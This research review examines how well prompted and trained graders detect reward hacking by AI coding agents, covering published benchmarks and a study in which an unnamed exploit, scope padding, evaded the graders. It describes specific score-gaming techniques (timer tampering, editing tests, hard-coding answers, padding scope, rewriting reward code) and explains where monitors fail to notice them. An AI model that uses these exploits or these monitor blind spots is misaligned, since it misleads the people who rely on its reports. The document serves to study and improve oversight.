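- **Criteria:** Changing an expected value so that a failing test passes is a violation. Repairing a test that contradicts the specification is not.
- **Examples:** Four to six short cases close to the boundary, some of them violations and some not.

The transcript follows in a separate message. The required output can be a single digit, a category, or a category with a rationale. OpenAI recommends asking for a rationale because it makes the model reason more carefully. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

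However, adding categories makes a policy longer. Early testing put the best length at 400–600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the models gave reasonable output with policies of about 10,000. Including several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A team that adds a paragraph for every new trick will eventually have to split its prompt.

A prompted language model might be able to judge a behaviour without examples of it, because the model is given the written policy and already has general knowledge about timers, tests and programs. If the policy forbids raising the score without making the program faster, the model can in principle infer that timer tampering is a violation. A traditional classifier, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from similarities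 among the labelled examples.

The grader has to detect the edit to the timing function, infer that the reported time no longer matches the real one, connect the false time to the score, and then apply the definition. It can describe the edit accurately and still fail at a later step.

### Three ways to write the definition

A closed list is the safest wording for avoiding false alarms, such as "Manipulation means editing the tests or writing expected answers into the program, and nothing else counts." A reviewer can check every flag against a named action. But a grader that follows this instruction correctly has to clear timer tampering, which is not on the list, so a better model would not help.

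Adding an "other manipulation" category gives the grader somewhere to put timer tampering, but unless the prompt also explains what belongs there, the grader has to rely on its own idea of manipulation. Some graders have no "other" category. With its standard prompt, YuFeng-XGuard, a grader that Lin, Liu and colleagues developed at Alibaba (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026), has to choose the single most relevant category from a list of "Safe" and 28 kinds of harm. An unlisted harm has to go into one of those 29 categories, and Yu and colleagues' ProGuard tests suggest that general-purpose models often force it into a listed harm.

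A definition can describe manipulation by its effect, such as "Manipulation is any action that raises the measured score without corresponding progress on the task." This covers timer tampering without naming it. It is also much harder to apply, because the grader must know how the score works and estimate what the score would have been without the action. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. An agent that misreads the specification and writes a wrong program may still pass a weak test, so the prompt has to distinguish errors from manipulation, and the boundary is often unclear.

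A team can combine all three by defining manipulation by its effect, listing the known forms as examples and allowing "other" as an answer. This is the design that failed on the unnamed exploit described below, although it seems the most sensible on paper.

### Adding a category without retraining

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Each model takes a policy and some content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the approach works especially well when a harm is emerging or developers have too few samples to train a classifier. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, to update policies faster than it could by retraining.

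The published accuracy figures don't test that claim directly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each test case came with several policies, and a model scored only if it got the label right for all of them. The 120b model did so in 46.3% of cases, the 20b model in 43.6%, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking in 43.2% and Safety Reasoner in 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies would be higher. If each case had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies per case or give separate results for new policies. It also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, so a written policy may be most useful before a team has collected many examples.

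Lin and colleagues tested YuFeng-XGuard on newly added categories. A developer gives the model a one-letter code, a name and a definition for each new category, and the model can then answer with that code. In one example, the new category was prohibited merchandise, which included hunting tools. The model classified a request for marketing copy about a mousetrap that catches weasels as prohibited merchandise.

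The training method is designed to make the model use the rule. A larger model took texts with known labels and wrote new rules that either kept or reversed each label, for instance by banning something previously allowed. The same text could be acceptable under one rule and a violation under another, so a model that judged the text alone would get many cases wrong.

Lin and colleagues built one test around rules added for an online shop and another around existing categories whose scope had widened or narrowed.

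| Grader | Added rules: recall | Added rules: precision | Changed scope: recall | Changed scope: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

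Nearly every flag was correct on added rules, though gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed about a third of the violations. When a familiar category was changed, between a third and a half of all flags were wrong, plausibly because the models kept applying the category's usual meaning. Reasoning before answering raised the recall of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, from 0.32 to 0.86 on added rules.

### How well graders follow unfamiliar rules

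YuFeng-XGuard's developers wrote both of those tests, and a rival team got a much worse result. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 1,000 cases, mostly agent transcripts, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. Half of the cases violated their policy. Some pairs of cases had the same transcript but different policies, so the correct answer depended on the rules.

YuFeng-XGuard caught 29.0% of the violations. It produced 139 invalidly formatted outputs, which counted as errors, but its recall would have been only 57% even if all of them had been correct detections. GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% but also flagged about 208 of the 500 compliant cases, giving it a precision of 69.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, caught 65.4% and produced 103 invalid outputs.

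Feng and colleagues' own AdaGuard-8B had the highest accuracy, 89.5%, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B, an older grader for user-written rules. On DynaBench, the test set that came with *DynaGuard* (2025), DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% and AdaGuard-8B 76.8%. Each grader outscored the other on the test set from its own developers. One possible reason, according to *LPG* (2026), a study of a competing grader, is that DynaGuard trained on DynaBench data and probably overfitted to its phrasing.

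*UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding written policies to a small grader's training data raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with the same kind of policies, but produced only minor gains on two others. A new category for coding agents could differ from a grader's training policies much more than these benchmarks do, so a team should test the grader on its own cases.

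Pasting a policy into the prompt of a grader with a fixed taxonomy is also not enough. Feng and colleagues did this with two versions of Qwen3Guard, which is trained to detect a set list of harms. Of the 267 violations in DynaBench, one version flagged five and the other six. Many of DynaBench's rules concern matters such as emojis, which a grader trained to find harm has learned to ignore.

The hardest test of rule-following is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The basic policies contain about 16 rules that a grader can judge separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or trigger another. The top level rewrites everything in a fictional framework with invented concepts, so that a grader has to learn the terms from the prompt. A grader gets credit only if it names every violated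 rule and no others, and there are about six violated rules on average.

| Grader | How it received the rules | Basic rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

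gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly on policies with exceptions until it was asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised. This costs more because the grader has to run once per rule, but the expense could be reasonable for a team with a long taxonomy. Neither method worked well for the invented framework, and none of the ten general-purpose models exceeded 14% on it when given the whole policy. Applying an ordinary-language description of a new behaviour is an easier task. Still, the drop suggests that models apply a definition better when it matches concepts they already know.

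Zhang and colleagues traced many errors on the basic rules to matching on surface cues. GPT-5.5 could treat a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, found related errors in a grader built from Microsoft's public definitions of sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Running on GPT-5, the grader had a recall of 0.917 on harmful user prompts but 0.479 on harmful model responses. Its precision on responses was 0.231, partly because few responses were harmful.

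Most of the errors on responses involved educational framing or the grader reacting to individual words, and adding a few examples to the prompt barely helped. These categories were long established and had published definitions. Evidently, a definition that works on one kind of text can fail on another even when the category is not new.

### The order-reconciliation task

In all of these tests, someone had already written a rule that covered the violation. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) examined what happens when no such rule exists. He ran five preregistered studies, fixing the criteria for success before collecting the data.

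An AI agent receives fictional orders and delivery records. For each required order, it must record what happened and how many items arrived, citing the correct delivery evidence, and then submit a report. Most of the studies used four required orders plus two others that were not part of the task. The agent sees a score:

$$\text{visible score} = \frac{\text{orders in scope that the agent marked complete}}{\text{orders in scope}}$$

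The agent controls both the scope and the completion marks, so it can raise the score through two known exploits. It can remove unfinished required orders from the scope, or mark orders complete without a reconciliation that cites valid evidence. Kezendirane measures true progress separately, as the share of required orders with a correct entry.

An honest agent's mistakes can also raise its score above its true progress. To separate this from manipulation, Kezendirane replayed every recorded action in a fresh copy of the environment, and a program checked whether the agent had used a known exploit. The program then repaired the final state by restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported marks. If the repair lowered the score, the exploit had inflated it.

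Three scripted episodes, each with six required orders, show why the repair is useful. All three ended with a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. One agent worked on all six orders but got three wrong, so there was nothing to repair and the score stayed at 1.0. Another reconciled three orders but marked all six complete, and clearing the unsupported marks lowered the score to 0.5. The third reconciled three orders and removed the other three from the scope, and restoring them also lowered the score to 0.5.

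The main comparison drew on 60 episodes from an agent that had not been asked to cheat, based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 14 were exploit attempts, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. The other two were left out of the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then graded the episodes. When Kezendirane gave both models the task itself, Gemini completed it in 9 of 10 tries and Llama in 2 of 10.

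One prompt, the closed list, limited manipulation to the two known exploits. The other defined it as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress, and gave the known exploits as examples. Both prompts allowed "other_gaming" as a category, although the closed-list prompt also stated that only the two listed actions count. A fixed check for the two known exploits served as a reference. In the results below, the graders received the task, the report, the full action log and a list of changes to the scope and completion marks. The AUROC measures how well exploit attempts were separated from honest failures whose score exceeded their true progress.

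| Grader | Definition | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Closed list | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed list | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | By effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two-rule check | Fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Depending on the prompt, Llama either flagged a lot or missed a lot. Gemini did clearly better and met the preregistered criterion of an AUROC of at least 0.70 and false alarms on at most 20% of honest failures. There were only 14 exploit attempts, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC with the effect definition is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The rule check did best, but it uses the same two conditions as the labels, so its perfect recall is close to guaranteed.

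### The exploit that no prompt named

The unseen exploit was scope padding, in which the agent adds orders that are not part of the task and completes them. Suppose an agent has finished two of the four required orders, so its visible score is 2/4, or 0.50. It then adds the two extra orders to the scope and reconciles them correctly. Its visible score rises to 4/6, or 0.67, but its true progress is still 0.50 because two required orders remain unfinished. The gap of 0.17 matches the one Kezendirane reports for the padding episodes in his replication.

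In general, if the agent has completed $a$ of $n$ required orders and adds $k$ extra ones that it also completes, the score rises by

$$\frac{a+k}{n+k} - \frac{a}{n} = \frac{k(n-a)}{n(n+k)}$$

This is positive whenever required orders remain unfinished, because the extra orders are all complete and pull the average up. The agent's records contain nothing false, but a reader who overlooks the denominator might see only an agent that did more work than required.

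Gemini flagged none of the five scripted padding episodes in the first test. Kezendirane then repeated the test with 25 new padding episodes and 25 honest failures that also left two required orders without a correct entry.

| Grader and evidence | Padding episodes flagged (of 25) | Honest failures flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, effect definition, action log | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action log | 25 | 0 |
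| Llama 3.1 8B, action log and state changes | 25 | 15 |
| Two-rule check | 0 | 0 |

Gemini flagged no padding episode with either prompt or either set of evidence, even though most of its explanations mentioned the behaviour. In the first test, 16 of 20 explanations accurately described the extra work. In the replication, 82 of 100 mentioned it, including all 25 written with the effect definition and the action log. One explanation from the first test cleared the agent because it had not used the score to cover up its unfinished required orders. That reasoning treats manipulation as concealment, although the prompt was about the effect on the score.

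The agent did real work on the extra orders, and "corresponding real progress" doesn't specify progress on the required ones, so a clearer definition might have produced a better result. But the prompt also counted any action that changes what the score measures instead of doing the work, and adding orders to the scope changes what it measures. Even with this broad definition and an "other_gaming" option, Gemini did not work out the effect on the fraction.

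Llama's perfect result is less useful than it looks, because with the action log, all 25 of its explanations described the agent as removing required orders from the scope, when it had added extra ones. Llama seems to have detected the scope change and matched it to an exploit it already had a description of. This is the "general flag, wrong description" outcome from the timer example. The flags would still lead a reviewer to the right transcripts, but the reviewer would look for a removal that never happened. When Llama also received the list of state changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures as well.

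Llama also raises many false alarms on ordinary work. In a separate study with an even smaller agent, Llama had the closed-list prompt and all the evidence, and it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Almost all of those failures scored below their true progress, so score inflation cannot explain the flags.

### How far the result reaches

These results come from one independent researcher and one synthetic task. All the padding episodes used to test the graders came from a single script, so the 25 replications are closer to repeated readings of one case than to 25 different exploits. Kezendirane took one answer per episode and ran Gemini with minimal thinking. The honest failures in the replication also had a larger gap between score and progress (0.5) than the padding episodes (0.17), which may be why Gemini flagged some of the honest failures.

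The agents also tried padding without prompting, in 11 of the 348 episodes they submitted across the two agent studies, although it raised the score only once. In the larger study, they attempted padding nine times and the known exploits four times, so a label set limited to the known exploits would have left out the more common behaviour.

Other research gives some reason to expect better results from stronger graders. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 had far higher recall under user-written rules than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it also raised many false alarms. More reasoning also helps with unfamiliar rules. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, its score under a more lenient matching measure rose by 14.5 points on the invented frameworks and changed little on the basic rules. Recognising padding likewise takes several steps of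 reasoning. But in those tests, a written rule specifically covered each violation, so they don't show that a stronger model would have flagged padding from a general definition.

Kezendirane describes mixed results from earlier studies of graders for agent misbehaviour. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found in *EvilGenie* (2025) that frontier models were highly effective at judging reward hacking on unambiguous contest-programming problems. Advani (2026), in *From confident closing to silent failure*, tested graders on agents that falsely claimed success. On one benchmark, no language-model grader exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, and the graders relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

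Kezendirane suggests asking the grader to recompute the score without the questioned action, but nobody has tested this on padding. This request would make the grader do the calculation that Gemini apparently skipped. The grader would still have to pick out the right action to question, which seems to have been the easier part, at least for Gemini.

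## Testing graders on categories they were not given

Kezendirane tested graders on padding by scripting an exploit that neither prompt named. A team that already has labelled transcripts can run a similar test with less work, called a held-out category test, by hiding one of its categories from the grader and then scoring the grader on it. Glass and colleagues ran one by withholding the rarer wolverine behaviours, and Yu and colleagues ran a version by removing half the categories from ProGuard's prompt. Most of the tests below gave encouraging results, but several hid less from the grader than they seem to.

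### How to run the test

Suppose an engineer has found and labelled 100 cases of timer tampering. The team wants to know what its grader would have done with them before anyone had described the behaviour. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the category to remove and decide where it ends. If some transcripts labelled "edits tests" also alter the timer, they have to go too.
2. Remove the category from everything the grader learns from. This includes the training examples, the worked examples in a prompt, the written definition and the name in the list of possible answers.
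3. Retrain the grader or rewrite its prompt, and set its threshold using only the categories that remain.
4. Score it on the removed transcripts, and on harmless ones to get the false-positive rate.
5. Score a second grader, which kept the category but is otherwise identical, on the same transcripts.
6. Put the category back, remove the next one and repeat.

The team also has to decide whether, to be correct, a grader only has to flag reward hacking or must also identify when no known category fits. A grader that labels timer tampering "hard-codes answers" meets the first standard but not the second.

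People often skip the fifth step and compare each held-out score with the grader's overall average instead. Some made-up recall figures show what goes wrong:

| Category | Recall with its examples | Recall without them | Real loss | Apparent change from the 80% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits tests | 95% | 90% | 5 points | up 10 points |
| Hard-codes answers | 85% | 75% | 10 points | down 5 points |
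| Tampers with the timer | 60% | 30% | 30 points | down 50 points |

Comparing against the average makes the grader seem better at spotting test edits after its examples of them are removed. When each category is removed in turn, the average loss is 15 points with or without this shortcut, so the shortcut mainly distorts the figures for individual categories. It can distort the whole result if a team removes only one or two categories.

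### Category, source and model

A transcript of timer tampering also comes from a particular dataset and a particular model. A team can hold out the behaviour category, the dataset or the model, and each choice tests something different.

Holding out the category removes all timer tampering from the training data, whichever dataset it came from. The grader is still trained on the same kinds of task, transcript layouts and model habits. Holding out the source removes one whole dataset. The grader may still be trained on the same kind of cheating from other datasets, but not on this dataset's tasks, format or labelling conventions. Holding out the model removes everything one model produced, so the grader has to recognise familiar kinds of cheating in a new model's style.

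A grader can pass one of these tests and fail another. If all the reward hacking in a dataset happens to come with long closing messages, a grader may learn to flag long closing messages. It would then do well on a held-out category from that dataset and badly on a new dataset.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) give some evidence that the model matters. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained the original and these versions on coding tasks that rewarded hacking, and all of them learned to hack. Three Claude models acted as monitors, each with its threshold set to give 2% false positives.

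In one set of programming tasks, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On these tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the constitution-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. On a second set, the monitors caught most hacks by either kind of model, although the smallest monitor missed more of the constitution-trained models' hacks when it could not read their reasoning. Nobody had trained the monitors on either model's hacks, so this was not strictly a held-out test. But the results do show that recall measured on one model's transcripts can overestimate recall on another's, even when the behaviour has the same name.

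### Removing one violation at a time

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) ran a rotation over six categories of harmful behaviour by coding agents, such as sending out private data, taking extra permissions and installing hidden backdoors. Language models wrote the transcripts, based on 127 incident patterns. In each harmful transcript, a label marks the step where the agent first goes wrong.

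The benchmark measures how soon a detector notices. Let $s_r$ be the first harmful step and $s_d$ the step where the detector first raises a flag. The early intervention rate is

$$\text{EIR}_3 = \frac{\text{harmful transcripts with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3}{\text{harmful transcripts that the detector flagged at any step}}$$

If the agent goes wrong at step 6, a flag at steps 6 to 9 counts as early. A flag at step 4 doesn't count, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet.

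Two of the detectors went through the rotation. One was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini prompted with a taxonomy and examples. The other was a set of 847 fixed text patterns.

| Held-out category | Judge | Fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Resource hijacking | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Supply chain attack | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Destructive action | 0.59 | 0.23 |
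| Covert persistence | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Overall rate, nothing held out | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The judge lost 0.02 on average and the patterns lost 0.07. The test is too easy to support Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that the judge generalises strongly across categories.

The test removed only the judge's worked examples of the held-out category. The description of the test includes no change to the taxonomy in the prompt, so the judge could probably still read that privilege escalation was a violation. A small loss in performance therefore shows that the judge can manage without examples of a category it has been told about, but not that it can recognise one that nobody has named.

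The early intervention rate also ignores missed cases. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 100 harmful transcripts, 36 of them early, for a rate of 0.60. If it flags only 20 without its examples, 12 of them early, the rate is still 0.60, although it catches a third as many cases in time. Multiplying the rate by recall would show the difference (0.36 against 0.12). Felicia and colleagues recommend this calculation elsewhere, but they report no recall for the rotation.

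The result for the fixed patterns is hard to interpret. The patterns have no training phase, so there was nothing obvious to remove. If the team had left them unchanged and scored them on each category, at least one of the six rates would be at or above the overall rate of 0.26, which is their weighted average. All six are below it, so something else must have changed. Without knowing what, it is risky to treat 0.07 as the loss caused by a missing category.

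A separate test in the same study used 108 harmful and 108 harmless transcripts from incident templates that had no role in developing the detectors. The incidents were new, but they belonged to the same six categories.

| Measure | Judge: familiar templates | Judge: new templates | Patterns: familiar templates | Patterns: new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early intervention rate | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
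| False-positive rate | 36.4% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 77.8% |

The patterns raised about four times as many false alarms on the new templates. Felicia and colleagues explain that the harmless transcripts in the familiar set came from the templates used to write the patterns, so these transcripts were unusually easy for the patterns and unusually hard for the judge. This may account for the false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the judge's recall also rose from 62% to 95%, so the two sets probably differ in other ways.

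The jump in false alarms shows that new harmless behaviour can impair a grader's performance as much as new harmful behaviour can. A held-out test that reuses the old harmless transcripts will not detect this.

### Removing four topics from a small classifier

A trained classifier allows a stricter test, because researchers can delete every labelled example of a category and retrain it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with LEG, a classifier that labels a user's prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words behind that label. The version they tested has 86 million parameters, which is very small compared with most language models. They trained one copy on WildGuardMix, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, and a second copy on the same data with four randomly chosen risk topics removed.

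The table gives the F1 score for the safe-or-unsafe decision on each topic, and for the choice of words that explain it.

| Removed topic | Decision: topic kept | Decision: topic removed | Words: topic kept | Words: topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
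| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

Both copies answer the same prompts, so this design provides the comparison that the StepShield rotation lacked. The decision barely changed on three topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe intent, and they call the copyright score reasonable for a topic it was not trained on.

The copyright result is probably worse than it sounds. WildGuardMix assigns risk topics to unsafe prompts, so the test prompts for one topic may all be unsafe. In that case LEG cannot raise a false alarm on them, its precision is 100%, and recall $R$ follows directly from the F1 score:

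$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

An F1 of 87.3 then corresponds to a recall of 77%, and an F1 of 62.2 to a recall of 45%. LEG would have gone from missing about a quarter of the copyright prompts to missing more than half.

LEG's result on disinformation is less impressive because the training data still included a nearly identical WildGuardMix topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". No remaining topic was that close to copyright, and a request to reproduce a novel contains little that looks dangerous. With only four topics, the pattern could be chance, but it would be expected if LEG recognises a new topic by its resemblance to those in its training data.

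Small differences in the table mean little, because a one-point change may reflect only one or two prompts. WildGuardMix has about 1,700 test items, according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025). Islam and Surdeanu report results for 14 topics, so the average topic has at most about 120 test prompts, and fewer once the safe ones are excluded.

LEG also had only two possible outputs, "safe" and "unsafe", before and after the removal, so it could not indicate that a prompt fitted no known topic. The test therefore measures whether a general "unsafe" flag still works after a topic is removed, which is the more urgent question for many teams.

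### Holding out whole datasets

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison for reward hacking, combining parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark with six behaviour categories. Timer tampering is no longer an unseen category in this benchmark, because "metric or timing manipulation" is one of its named subcategories.

They first tested six language models, none specially trained for the task, on 5,021 transcripts and single answers from six of the datasets. Two of these datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long records of agents using tools. Of the five models that graded all six datasets, four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower.

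This gap doesn't isolate the effect of tool use, and Quan and colleagues don't claim that it does. MALT and TRACE also differ from the others in length, in the mix of behaviours, in how the researchers got models to misbehave and in how people checked the labels. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE. Still, a team that wants to monitor coding agents should expect its grader to do worse than its average score on a mixed benchmark.

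Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on five of the six datasets and scored it on the sixth. They repeated this with each dataset held out in turn, using three random seeds each time. The model learned to answer YES for reward hacking and NO for clean behaviour. Its score for each case was the probability it gave to YES divided by the sum of the probabilities it gave to YES and NO, so 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO would give a score of 0.75.

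| Held-out dataset | Test cases | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after | Category that also disappeared from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | none |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | none |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | none |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | deception |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | reward tampering |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | none |
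| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 | |

Fine-tuning improved performance on five datasets but seriously reduced it on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. This dataset contains short tasks whose instructions reveal how the answer will be scored. Khursheed and colleagues give the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". An answer that cheats on this task may look like an ordinary, slightly gushing note.

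The cause of the drop is unclear. School of Reward Hacks is the largest of the six datasets, so removing it left the smallest training set, 2,354 cases. More than half of the remaining cases came from Jozdien, and the model may have learned that dataset's peculiarities. The two categories in School of Reward Hacks, gaming the style of an answer and gaming its evaluation, are also the two in Jozdien, so a lack of relevant categories does not explain the drop, at least at the level of the benchmark's labels.

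The last column of the table shows the reverse. Countdown-Code was the only one of the six datasets with reward tampering, where the agent rewrites the code that calculates its reward, and MALT was the only one with deception. Removing either dataset from training therefore removed a whole category, yet the fine-tuned model improved on both missing categories. It got worse on two categories that were present in its training data, so category labels alone are a poor guide to how unfamiliar a transcript will be.

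The Countdown-Code result needs care, though. The model scored 0.969 before any fine-tuning, so the dataset was already easy. In every Countdown-Code hack, the agent rewrites a test file and removes a particular check. TRACE, which stayed in the training data, also has cases of agents modifying tests. A person would probably call these the same trick, although RH-Detect puts one under reward tampering and the other under evaluation gaming.

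How researchers obtain the hacks may also matter. Four of the six datasets, with 85% of the test cases, contain hacks produced by prompting a model to cheat or misbehave. MALT mixes prompted and unprompted behaviour, and only the Countdown-Code hacks are entirely unprompted. A model that was prompted to cheat may do so more openly than one that learned to cheat during training. The high score on Countdown-Code shows that a grader trained mostly on prompted hacks can recognise unprompted ones, but that dataset covers only one simple trick in a simple game.

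In another experiment, Quan and colleagues split the cases at random, so all six datasets appeared in both the training and the test data. The fine-tuned model then reached an AUROC of 0.997. The two experiments differ in some details, but a team that had run only the random split would have thought its grader almost perfect, even though the AUROC on unfamiliar datasets averaged 0.895 and was 0.729 on the worst one.

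Changing the format hurt performance even more. The benchmark also has a multiple-choice part, where the grader judges a selected answer. Fine-tuning on free-form transcripts lowered the model's AUROC on this part from 0.587 to 0.445, which is worse than chance. Training on multiple-choice items and testing on transcripts lowered the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.492.

Fine-tuning also made the model more confident in some of its mistakes. A standard penalty for misplaced confidence is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, and it rose from 0.550 to 1.373. The penalty is 0.69 when the correct answer gets a probability of 50% and 4.6 when it gets 1%, so a few confident errors are enough to raise the average. This makes it harder to use low confidence to pick cases for human review, since the model may be confident in its wrong answers.

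Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the failing case. The model reasoned before stating a probability and was rewarded for accurate probabilities. Its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The new method avoided the large drop, but they ran it only once.

### Why held-out scores can be too high

A held-out category is one that somebody has already noticed, described and labelled. The behaviours people notice first may well be easier to notice, for graders as well as people. Suppose coding agents cheat in ten ways and people have found six of them. A grader catches 80% of the cases of each of these six when it is held out, but only 20% of the cases of each of the other four. A full rotation, which holds out each of the six in turn, gives 80%, but the average over all ten is 56%, and the grader will catch only 20% of the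 cases of the next one people discover.

Removing a category from the training data or the prompt also leaves a language model's general knowledge intact. Felicia and colleagues point out that the six violations in StepShield all appear in public catalogues of cyberattacks and AI incidents. GPT-4.1-mini's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of privilege escalation, so deleting a few examples from its prompt tests whether it can detect the category without them. Even a small classifier such as LEG starts from a network pretrained on a large amount of general text.

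Similar cases can also remain on both sides of the split. Quan and colleagues made sure that no identical prompt appeared in both training and test data, but they note that this doesn't exclude paraphrases, or cases that the model saw during its original training. Islam and Surdeanu measured overlap in wording between their datasets by finding, for each test prompt, the training prompt with the highest Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words the two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Write fake vaccine news" and "write fake vaccine reviews" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6.

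No WildGuardMix test prompt reached a similarity of 0.7 with any training prompt in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. In the other direction, 10.2% of AEGIS2.0 test prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 to a WildGuardMix training prompt. A score on those prompts would be weak evidence of generalisation. The researchers did not make this comparison for the four removed topics, where it would have been especially informative. Even then, low overlap in wording wouldn't show that the test requests were new, because two prompts can make the same request in different words.

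All these problems push the score up, but a held-out score can also be too low. Removing a large category shrinks the training set, as it did with School of Reward Hacks, and a grader in real use would not have lost that data. A team can check for this by removing the same number of random cases from the other categories and comparing the results.

### Behaviours reported after the grader was fixed

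Defenders of the held-out test can reasonably reply to these objections that no other kind of test can be scored. Calculating recall requires a set of true cases that somebody has already recognised, so a behaviour nobody has identified cannot appear in any test set.

But the team only needs to know the cases when it calculates the score, not when it builds the grader. It can therefore save a fixed copy of the grader, including the model version, the prompt and the threshold. As people report new kinds of cheating, the team collects cases and runs the saved copy on them. Nobody could have fitted the grader to these behaviours, even by accident, and they were not in the model's pretraining data if the first report came after that data was collected.

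RH-Detect already contains some of the material for such a test. After finishing their experiments, Quan and colleagues added two datasets, Terminal Wrench and CheatBench, which together have over 11,000 usable transcripts. They have not scored any grader on either dataset. One of the graders they used is a version of Qwen 3.5 Flash dated 23 February, and Terminal Wrench came out in April 2026. Running that version on Terminal Wrench would be a fair test on later transcripts but only a partial test on later behaviours, because many of the tricks in Terminal Wrench, such as faking a program's output, are old.

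One drawback of waiting is that the results arrive months later, when the team may have replaced the grader. The test will also overstate the grader's recall if the grader itself flagged the first cases of the new behaviour. The test should therefore use behaviours that were discovered another way, for example because a user complained or an engineer happened to read the transcript.

A team that can't wait could have one group choose or invent a form of cheating and keep it secret while another group builds the grader. This prevents the second group from writing a "general" definition that happens to fit the hidden case. Secrecy doesn't remove the model's prior knowledge, and the invented behaviour may be unlike anything agents really do.

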